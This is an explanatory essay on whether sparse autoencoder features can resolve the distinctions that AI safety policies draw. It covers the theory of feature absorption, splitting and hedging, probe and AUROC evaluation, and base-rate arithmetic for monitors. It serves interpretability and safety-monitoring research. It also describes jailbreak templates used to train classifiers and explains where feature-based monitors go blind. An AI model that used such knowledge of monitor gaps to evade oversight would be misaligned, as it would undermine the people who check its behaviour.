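# Can Sparse Autoencoder Features Resolve the Fine Distinctions That Safety Policies Draw?

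## What safety policies ask for and what a sparse dictionary provides

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called a dictionary. Each direction, together with how strongly it is active at a given point in a text, is a feature. People can often name a feature, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "discussions of neuroscience", by reading the passages that activate it. SAEs are used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Part of their appeal is that if a feature represented weapons chemistry, a company could monitor it and intervene when it became active.

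AI companies publish safety policies, which set out what their models may help with and what their customers may do. These policies usually allow some requests about a subject and prohibit others, and the two kinds often share most of their words. A sparse dictionary therefore helps to enforce a policy only to the extent that its features distinguish the requests the policy allows from those it prohibits.

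One person asks what methamphetamine is, what chemicals it contains and why it does so much damage. Another asks for the amounts, temperatures and reaction times for making it. Both requests name the same drug and probably share much of their technical vocabulary, but a model is allowed to answer only the first.

Fiction provides another example. One user asks for a scene in which two burglars argue on a dark street about how to get into a house. Another describes his neighbour's house, says he plans to break in on Friday, and asks what his plan has missed. Both requests involve windows, alarms and sleeping residents, but a model may write the scene and should refuse to improve the plan.

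### Where the policies put the line

The drug example comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The rule behind the example bars detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities. It has no exception for historical or informational questions, so whether an answer is allowed depends on its level of detail, whatever reason the user gives.

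Elsewhere in the same document, the user's purpose determines whether the model should answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should answer, since this is school geometry, and may add a note about safety. If the user says he is building the bomb and wants to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse to do the same calculation, because helping would implicitly endorse the crime. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with a bomb but then gives the volume anyway. The model must never question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so it has to tell the two cases apart from what is already in the conversation.

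Whether content is allowed also depends on its context. OpenAI bars erotica and extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts. A model may quote a line of extremist propaganda in a critical explanation of why such language does harm, but not without that framing. It can sometimes translate or summarise forbidden material if the user pasted the material in and the model adds nothing to it.

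These details come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI issued a new one on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority among instructions fundamentally the same. He also complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI, however, says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it keeps its examples few and often picks hard prompts near an important boundary. The disagreement matters for SAEs because testing a dictionary against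 a policy requires labelled cases close to the line, and a published policy supplies a few dozen at best.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, governs what customers do with the company's model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes in this edition clarify older rules. The policy prohibits particular uses of the model and does not exclude any industry as such. It forbids the illegal production and sale of controlled substances, so a licensed manufacturer could presumably ask about the same compounds. Customers may look for software vulnerabilities only with the system owner's authorisation. The ban on impersonating real people to mislead an audience does not cover clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction, whereas the ban on sexualising minors expressly includes fictional settings.

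Anthropic also trains separate models, called constitutional classifiers, to catch attempts to extract dangerous information from Claude. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written outline of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of such a dataset in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It held about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to elicit information about building biological weapons and half harmless. The pipeline then put prompts into jailbreak templates (stock wordings meant to get round a model's refusals), translated them into other languages or enciphered them. A prompt keeps its label even though almost all of its surface features change, so the policy has to group requests that look very different, rather than separate similar-looking ones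 as in the chemistry pair.

A policy distinction usually combines a topic with some mixture of intent, level of detail and setting, and the mixture varies from rule to rule. Some of this information may not be in the text. For example, a security researcher's authorisation depends on a contract, and the adjusted safeguards that Anthropic lets verified life scientists apply for depend on the account. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who might be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. OpenAI concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. No dictionary can recover a fact that never reached the model, so it would be unfair to count such cases against SAEs. A fair test uses pairs like the two above, where a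 careful reader could tell from the text which side of the line a request falls on.

### From activations to features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. A single number in this vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up some of the others. If few features are active at a time, this interference is limited, and a decoder that ignores small values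 can suppress much of it.

An SAE is an attempt to find those directions from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and their formulation is a convenient one. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for an activation with $D$ numbers and $F$ for the number of features in the dictionary, which is its width. The encoder computes how strongly feature $i$ is on:

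$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

It takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector, adds a learned bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, which is all that ReLU means. With a bias of −2, for instance, a feature stays off until the dot product passes 2. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active feature, each scaled by its strength:

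$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Training adjusts both sets of vectors to make the following loss small, on average, over activations from a large body of text:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2 \; f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

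The first sum is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, and it penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises feature activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each feature's penalty is proportional to its strength times the length of its decoder vector. Without the length factor, training could shrink the strengths and stretch the vectors to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers want this term to produce a low L0, meaning that few features are active on an average token. Because a count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss penalises total strength instead.

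This formula does not refer to a policy, a label or a user's purpose. Training favours features that help reconstruct the activations from ordinary text while keeping few features active. A feature will separate an overview from a recipe only if that distinction happens to help with reconstruction. The penalty on feature activity also tends to split general concepts into narrow ones (feature splitting) and to leave gaps in the general ones that remain (feature absorption).

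The dictionaries that researchers now use range in width from tens of thousands of features to tens of millions. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which in the widest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000. Width overstates the number of usable features, because many never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed off over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the narrowest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the widest, which leaves roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million alive features. The widest dictionary therefore has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many alive ones. However, a feature for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens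 would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly, and some of what a safety policy forbids may well be that rare in ordinary text.

### Three senses of "resolve"

Saying that a dictionary "resolves" a policy distinction can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

In the strictest sense, resolving a distinction requires a single feature that fires on only one side of the line, such as on the burglary plan but not on the burglary scene. This standard, single-feature resolution, is demanding, but meeting it would give a monitor that a person could check at a glance. Templeton and colleagues found features for dangerous and criminal content, including the production of biological weapons, but they cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such features, because knowing about lies, for example, differs from telling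 them. Many of their features also respond both to concrete instances of something and to abstract discussion of it, so the same feature fires on code with a security hole and on an essay about security holes. They present this as a strength, and it is an impressive finding about abstraction in language models, but anyone enforcing a rule on hacking would need to distinguish the code from the essay.

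Small-set resolution is a weaker standard, met when a few features together separate the two sides even though none does so alone. One feature might respond to illicit drugs, another to measured quantities and a third to step-by-step instructions, and a prompt that activated all three would probably be a request for a recipe. A person could still inspect the features behind the classification. Because the policies themselves combine topic, intent, detail and setting, a small set of features seems a more natural way for a dictionary to capture them than a single feature. The lack of a "forbidden chemistry" feature would not by itself mean that a dictionary had failed.

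The weakest sense is reconstruction-level resolution, in which the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ still differs between the two sides in a way that a classifier can learn. The difference may be spread over hundreds of features, none with an apt name, in which case the dictionary preserves the distinction but doesn't make it easier for a person to see. The reconstruction may also lose a distinction that is present in the language model's activations. The reconstructions that Templeton and colleagues obtained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and a distinction could lie in the remaining variance of up to 35%.

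If a single feature resolves a distinction, then a small set of features does too, because the set can consist of that one feature. However, a small set can resolve a distinction that no single feature resolves, and a good result at the level of the reconstruction does not imply that a single feature or a small set resolves the distinction.

### Probes, scores and base rates

To tell whether an SAE has lost something, one needs to know what was in the activation to begin with. The standard instrument is the linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a model's raw activations. It learns one weight per dimension and a bias, and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

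$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. Training adjusts the weights by binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. A request contains many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining them. Cunningham and colleagues average the activations over the whole prompt in one variant. In another they score each token and take the highest value of a running average, so that a short dangerous passage does not drown in a long harmless document.

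A probe has an advantage over an SAE because researchers choose a property beforehand and test whether the activations carry it, whereas an SAE learns its directions from unlabeled data. Shi and colleagues draw the same contrast. If a probe on raw activations separates the overview from the recipe and nothing built on the dictionary does, the SAE has lost or scattered information that was in the model's activations. If the probe fails as well, the problem may be the model, the choice of layer or the labels. A successful probe shows only that the property is present in the activation, which Shi and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, well below showing that the network uses it.

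A k-sparse probe is a classifier that can use only $k$ features of a dictionary, for instance the $k$ whose average strength differs most between the two classes. With $k = 1$, it tests whether a single feature resolves the distinction, and with $k$ at five or twenty, it tests whether a small set does. To test resolution at the reconstruction level, researchers can train an ordinary linear probe on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and compare it with one trained on $\mathbf{x}$.

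The usual score for such classifiers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates, which matters most in a monitor. A classifier that ranks 90% of harmful requests above every harmless one and scores the rest at random has an AUROC of 0.95. So does one that ranks every harmful request above 95% of the harmless ones and below the remaining 5%, but this second classifier catches nothing until it has raised false alarms on 5% of harmless requests. Those requests are likely to come from toxicologists and crime writers, whom the policy is meant to let through. Cunningham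 and colleagues reject ordinary AUROC because it is unreliable at low false-positive rates, and use a version that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Low false-positive rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of the harmful requests (its recall) and flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 0.9%. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless requests, like the training data of Cunningham and colleagues, the same monitor would have a precision of almost 99%. For half of its flags on live traffic to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about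 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000. A company could still use a monitor with 0.9% precision to select requests for a slower and better classifier, but it could not act on the flags alone.

The same arithmetic shows how a feature could score well without resolving any policy distinction. Suppose that a feature fires on nine in ten requests about dangerous chemistry, whatever their purpose or level of detail, and on nothing else, and that legitimate requests of this kind make up 1.1% of harmless traffic. The feature then has a recall of 90% on harmful chemistry requests and a false-positive rate of about 1%, just like the monitor above, and its AUROC on general traffic is about 0.945. On a test of only these chemistry requests, half of them permitted and half forbidden, its AUROC would be 0.5.

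## Why training for sparsity splits and absorbs concepts

The way SAEs are trained gives reason to expect that a real chemistry feature would fire on fewer relevant requests than the nine in ten imagined above. When a specific concept occurs only together with a more general one, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty without losing accuracy by keeping the general feature off wherever the specific feature is on. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption and proved that it lowers the loss in a simple case.

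### The absorption proof

Suppose a language model represents the general concept "dangerous substance" by a direction $\mathbf{g}$ in its activations, and the specific concept "sarin", a nerve agent, by a direction $\mathbf{s}$. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Sarin is a dangerous substance, so $\mathbf{s}$ never occurs without $\mathbf{g}$. A token's activation is then $\mathbf{0}$ if the token involves neither concept, $\mathbf{g}$ if it involves some other dangerous substance, and $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ if it involves sarin. Let $p_{10}$ be the share of tokens with activation $\mathbf{g}$ and $p_{11}$ the share with $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$.

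The proof considers a dictionary of two features without biases. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets their encoder and decoder vectors:

$$\text{general feature:}\quad \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_1 = \mathbf{g}-\delta\mathbf{s}, \qquad \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_1 = \mathbf{g}$$

$$\text{sarin feature:}\quad \mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_2 = \mathbf{s}, \qquad \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_2 = \mathbf{s}+\delta\mathbf{g}$$

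At $\delta = 0$, each feature matches one concept. As $\delta$ rises, the encoder of the general feature subtracts more of the sarin direction, and the decoder of the sarin feature adds more of the general direction to compensate.

On a token with activation $\mathbf{g}$, the general feature fires at strength 1 and the sarin feature stays off, so the reconstruction is $\mathbf{g}$. On a sarin token, the general feature fires at $(\mathbf{g}-\delta\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}) = 1-\delta$ and the sarin feature at 1. The reconstruction is

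$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g} + (\mathbf{s}+\delta\mathbf{g}) = \mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s},$$

which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. In its simplest form, the L1 cost, it is the sum of the strengths, which comes to 1 on a token with activation $\mathbf{g}$ and to $2-\delta$ on a sarin token. The average over all tokens is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2-\delta).$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, at a rate of $p_{11}$, so training that follows the slope of the loss pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

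Suppose that 40 of 1,000 tokens involve a dangerous substance other than sarin and 10 involve sarin. The totals are as follows.

| $\delta$ | Strength of general feature on a sarin token | Active features, total | L1 cost, total | L1 cost weighted by column length, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 56.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 60 | 51 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 54.1 |

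The number of active features doesn't change until $\delta$ reaches 1, because a feature that fires weakly still counts as active. The L1 penalty falls the whole time $\delta$ is rising, which is how training reaches the absorbed solution. At $\delta = 1$, the general feature fires on 40 of the 50 relevant tokens. Its sensitivity, the share of relevant inputs on which it fires, is 80% overall and zero for sarin. A person who read the passages that activate it would see only dangerous substances, and would probably label it "dangerous substances" without noticing that it misses sarin.

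The table includes its last column because the proof leaves the decoder columns unnormalised. The sarin feature's decoder column has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder column, so the penalty on a sarin token becomes $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This penalty still falls over the whole range from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1$, but absorption now reduces it by 0.59 per sarin token instead of 1. Forcing every decoder column to have length 1 gives the same figures, because the sarin feature then has to fire more strongly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two conventions always have the same optimal solutions, up to rescaling.

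Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only a single family of dictionaries, with perpendicular concepts of fixed strength, unnormalised columns and no biases. Full absorption has the lowest penalty within that family, but the proof doesn't rule out a better dictionary outside it. For this two-concept case, the triangle inequality rules out some of those alternatives. If several columns, scaled by their strengths, add up to an activation, their length-weighted strengths must total at least the length of that activation. Full absorption achieves exactly this minimum, with a penalty of 1 for $\mathbf{g}$ and $\sqrt{2}$ for $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, so no exact reconstruction without a bias has a lower weighted penalty. The argument doesn't cover dictionaries that use biases or allow some reconstruction error.

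### Absorption in toy models

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data to test whether absorption occurs. The data contained four concepts with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAEs had four features. One concept was present in 25% of the samples and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, each feature matched one concept. The researchers then made one rare concept occur only together with the common one. The feature for the common concept stopped activating whenever that rare concept was present, and the decoder column for the rare concept contained both directions. The other two concepts were unaffected.

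Real concepts vary in strength and rarely nest perfectly, so Chanin and colleagues tested both conditions. When the common concept's strength varied a little, its feature fired at 0.22 on samples where both concepts had strength 1, at 0.12 when the common concept had strength 0.9, and not at all when it had strength 0.75. They call this partial absorption. The rare concept's feature combines the two concepts' directions in a fixed ratio, so the common feature fires weakly to correct the mismatch. Partial absorption also appeared when the rare concept accompanied the common one only 95% of the time, though the common feature then fired at 0.67 on samples containing both. A monitor that raised an alarm when the common feature reached 0.5 would catch those samples but miss the ones where strength varied.

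Absorption also occurred in a toy version of a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activation strength and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. So the L1 penalty is not the only sparsity pressure that causes absorption. In SAEs trained on real language models, the same researchers found a feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short". They also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

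### Splitting and the loss of the general concept

Absorption keeps a general feature from activating on some examples of its concept. Feature splitting can eliminate the general feature entirely, as when a wider dictionary replaces one feature for mathematics with separate features for algebra and geometry.

Suppose that ten dangerous substances each have their own direction, perpendicular to the others and to the general direction $\mathbf{g}$, and that every relevant token involves exactly one of them. A dictionary with one general and ten specific features activates two features on each relevant token, for a penalty of 2. If each specific column also includes $\mathbf{g}$, one active feature is enough and the length-weighted penalty is 1.41. The general feature is then no longer needed, and training can reuse it for something else. The dictionary no longer has a single feature for the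 concept that the policy names, so anyone who wants to monitor that concept has to find all ten specific features and combine them.

Whether splitting is a problem depends on the use. Chanin and colleagues found two features for tokens beginning with L in one dictionary, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. They regard such a split as fairly harmless, since both features are easy to identify and together they cover the concept. That is reasonable for letters, but a policy category has no fixed list of members, so it is hard to know when a set of features covers all of it.

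Narrow features don't always correspond to finer concepts in the language model, because the loss can favour a finer dictionary even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with no structure beyond two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

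Dorrell shows that, in the limit of unlimited width, the best dictionary has one feature for each direction from the dictionary's bias in which activations lie. This is because whenever two features with different columns are active on the same activation, a single feature pointing straight at that activation can reproduce it with a smaller sparsity penalty. Splitting ends only when every activation is reconstructed to within a distance set by the sparsity penalty. Training sets contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so real dictionaries are far from this limit, but nothing in the objective makes splitting stop at the level of generality that a policy uses.

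A different calculation suggests when a general direction might survive. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an activation in which $k$ specific concepts from the same family are present at once. Each consists of the shared direction plus its own perpendicular part of size $\alpha$. The dictionary pays a fixed price $\lambda$ for every active feature, however strong. Using $k$ specific features costs $\lambda k$ and is exact. Using only the general feature costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

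$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two concepts present, the threshold is $2\alpha^2$, and with many it approaches $\alpha^2$. With only one, the general feature is never cheaper. On this model, activations that combine several dangerous substances favour a general feature, while those that involve a single substance favour a specific one, and a request for a recipe usually concerns a single substance. The formula compares only these two pure strategies. Among trained SAEs on artificial data, 12 of 16 settings switched close to the predicted point, and the other four kept general and specific directions side by side. (Confusingly, Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the case where the general direction replaces the specific ones.)

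### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary might reduce splitting and absorption, but it creates another problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has fewer features than there are concepts, training blends correlated concepts into one feature. This happens because the loss uses squared error, so getting two concepts slightly wrong can add less to the loss than missing one of them completely.

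The sarin example shows the effect. Suppose that the dictionary has room for only one feature, with the same direction $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{g}+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{s}$ in its encoder and decoder. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on a token with activation $\mathbf{g}$ and $1-\sin 2\theta$ on a sarin token. Over the 1,000 tokens, the total is

$$40\sin^2\theta + 10\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A pure "dangerous substance" feature ($\theta = 0$) has a total error of 10. The error is lowest, at about 7.6, when $\theta = 13^\circ$. The feature is then roughly $0.97\,\mathbf{g}+0.23\,\mathbf{s}$, so it contains about a quarter as much sarin as "dangerous substance". In the toy experiment, the specific concept also accompanied the general one 20% of the time, and the trained feature mixed the two in about the same ratio as here.

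The result depends on how the concepts are related. If they occur independently, the feature represents only one of them, although the decoder bias picks up some of the missing concept. If they are positively correlated but each can occur alone, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent the blending. The penalty doesn't prevent it in a strict hierarchy, because adding some of the specific concept doesn't make the feature fire more often. If the concepts are negatively correlated, the feature includes a negative component of the missing one, and a stronger penalty doesn't prevent that either.

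The blended feature in this example detects dangerous substances better than the absorbed one. It fires on all 50 relevant tokens, at about 0.97 on most of them and 1.20 on sarin. But a blended feature can fire wrongly when the second concept occurs without the first. For example, a feature that blends "dangerous substance" with "laboratory equipment" might fire on a school experiment. Hedging therefore tends to reduce a feature's specificity, the extent to which it fires only on the concept it is named for, whereas absorption reduces its sensitivity.

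Changing the width replaces one fault with the other. In the sarin example, the general feature is contaminated when it is the only feature. Adding a second feature cleans the general feature's decoder column but stops it firing on sarin, and there is no width between one and two that could avoid both faults. In a real dictionary, general features probably fail to fire on common cases that have their own features and are also contaminated by rarer cases that don't. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest narrow dictionaries inside wider ones, reduce absorption but are more prone to hedging.

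Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the directions of the new ones. If the old features had been blends, they should lose the parts that the new features now represented. The movement was greatest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer and shrank with width, but even at 65,536 features, the widest dictionary they tried, it was greater than chance would produce.

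Shi and colleagues point out that a language model may itself merge correlated concepts, in which case an SAE feature that blends them describes the model correctly.

### Which arrangements are stable

The examples so far involve particular small dictionaries. Dorrell asks more generally which arrangements of concepts can be optimal. Dorrell leaves out the encoder and chooses the strength of every feature on every token directly, so the analysis describes the best possible sparse code, which a real SAE may not reach. No small change to an optimal code can lower the loss, and this limits how its features can be related.

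For two features the test is short. Take one of them and look only at the tokens on which it is off. Divide the other feature's strength $z$ on each of those tokens by its average $\bar z$ over all tokens, and subtract 1. The results must span a range that includes $-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two decoder columns:

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min\left(\frac{z}{\bar z}-1\right),\ \max\left(\frac{z}{\bar z}-1\right)\right] \quad \text{over tokens where the chosen feature is off.}$$

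Suppose a sarin feature fires at strength 1 on 10 tokens in 1,000. Its average is 0.01, so its rescaled value is 99 when it is on and −1 when it is off. If sarin occurred independently of the general feature, both values would appear while the general feature was off. The range would run from −1 to 99, and any angle between the two columns would satisfy the condition. In a hierarchy, sarin is always off when the general feature is off, so the only value is −1. That requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two columns would have to be identical. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a general feature and a specific feature nested inside it.

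Absorption removes the conflict because, once the general feature is off on sarin tokens, the range includes the value 99, which satisfies the test. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. These categories are stable if their columns are perpendicular and some tokens belong to none of them, or at any angle if at least about half of all tokens belong to none. Concepts that don't exclude each other can also be stable, as long as each varies over its full range while the other is absent.

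Hedging can also be derived without a toy experiment, from a related condition that covers concepts the dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog feature must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. On the kind of web text used to train the SAE, none of about 14 million pairs of features violated it. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, some pairs did, and in most of these, one feature fired on that data only when the other did, forming a hierarchy. These results fit the theory well, but the test included only features that were active often enough to measure, which probably excluded features for some of the content that policies forbid. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient,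 so meeting it doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal.

In practice, training may stop before it reaches an optimum. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the reconstruction error alone, for data in which concepts are very sparse. They prove that hierarchies of concepts create arrangements in which, for example, one feature responds to border collies and another to all other dogs. Training can get stuck in these arrangements because they can be partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the error. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

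Tang and colleagues also prove that a dictionary wider than the number of concepts can reconstruct the data perfectly even if none of its features matches a concept. On their benchmark of 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active recovered about 85% of the concepts, while a ReLU SAE of the same width recovered none by the same criterion.

### What the theory predicts for harmful chemistry

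A policy category such as "harmful chemistry" covers sarin, methamphetamine and many other cases. If a language model represents the category as a direction they all share, the theory predicts a general feature that fails to activate on some of them. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty in proportion to how often a case occurs, so these gaps should appear first at the cases that are most common in the training text. A "harmful chemistry" feature might then activate on an obscure toxin but not on the best-known nerve agent. Widening the dictionary would add gaps and might eventually remove the general feature.

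Absorption and splitting preserve the information about the general concept. Reconstruction is perfect at every stage of the derivation, so a linear probe on the reconstructed activations would detect the concept as well as a probe on the originals. In the worked example, a classifier that used both features would catch all 50 relevant tokens. However, a single feature is less likely to resolve the category, and the number of features needed to resolve it rises, perhaps from one to hundreds.

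These gaps concern whether a feature covers harmful chemistry at all. Whether features separate harmful chemistry from legitimate chemistry depends on how the dictionary splits the topic. If it splits chemistry by substance, it gets features that fire on both the methamphetamine overview and the recipe, because both involve the same substance.

The same pressure could also produce useful features. A drug recipe combines an illicit drug, measured quantities and step-by-step instructions. If these are perpendicular directions of equal strength, three separate features give a sparsity penalty of 3, while one feature for the combination gives $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. A wide enough dictionary could therefore gain a feature for drug recipes, which is close to what the policy forbids. But the reduction in penalty again depends on how often the combination occurs, so features for cake recipes and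 laboratory protocols would presumably come first.

At moderate widths, it may be more realistic to hope for a few separate features for quantities, instructions and illicit drugs. Quantities and instructions occur without illicit drugs in cookery and carpentry, and drugs occur without instructions in news reports. Each varies freely while the other is absent, and Dorrell finds this kind of arrangement stable.

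Intent looks harder, because planning a real burglary always involves the subject of burglary, just as sarin always involves a dangerous substance. If the SAE learns a separate feature for plans, the general burglary feature may fail to fire on the requests that matter most. If it doesn't, the burglary feature may include a little of the missing direction through hedging and fire somewhat more strongly on plans than on stories.

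These arguments assume that policy concepts, like the concepts in the proofs, are fixed directions that are either present or absent on a given token. But level of detail varies by degree, and a user's purpose may emerge only over several sentences. A model may also have no single direction that separates "harmful" from "legitimate", in which case a general feature has nothing to match and the absorption proof doesn't apply. Even where the assumptions hold, the proofs establish only which way the loss pushes a dictionary, and how far training has pushed a particular dictionary has to be measured.

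## How wide a dictionary must be before a rare concept gets its own feature

One way to measure a dictionary's coverage is to list concepts and look for a feature for each. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but their counts are still useful because they relate a dictionary's width to the rarity of the concepts in it.

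### Counting features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The narrowest dictionary, with about a million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two in its place, and the widest, with 34 million, had eleven more specific ones. The wider dictionaries also covered new subjects. Both had a group of earthquake features near their San Francisco features, and this group had no counterpart in the narrowest dictionary.

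To test coverage more systematically, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature from the passages that activated it, and a human rater judged whether any of the five explanations identified the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists" would not have counted, but "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just have passed.

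This test is lenient in that a feature can pass on its description even if it is inactive at most mentions of the concept. But the test can also miss a suitable feature, because only the top five features on the last token count.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports finding features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even in its widest dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them, so the dictionary lacked dedicated features for some boroughs the model knew. Chemical elements that came up often in the training text almost always had a feature, while those that came up rarely did not.

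### The frequency rule

Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship for four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each and kept to those with a single, fairly unambiguous name. To estimate a concept's frequency, they searched a sample resembling the SAE's training text for the name with a space on either side. (This overcounts a few, such as "lead".)

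In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a feature rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve, and the rise came at roughly the same frequency in all four categories. The point at which a feature became more likely than not was slightly below the inverse of the number of alive features:

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

For the three dictionaries, this is about one mention in 1.0 million tokens, one in 2.7 million and one in 11.7 million. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the three curves nearly coincided.

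A simple model explains why common concepts get features before rare ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) assume each concept is either present or absent. Each time a concept occurs, the loss is 1 if the dictionary has no feature for it, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it does. A feature for a concept of frequency $p_i$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so a dictionary of $N$ features minimizes the loss by covering the $N$ most common concepts.

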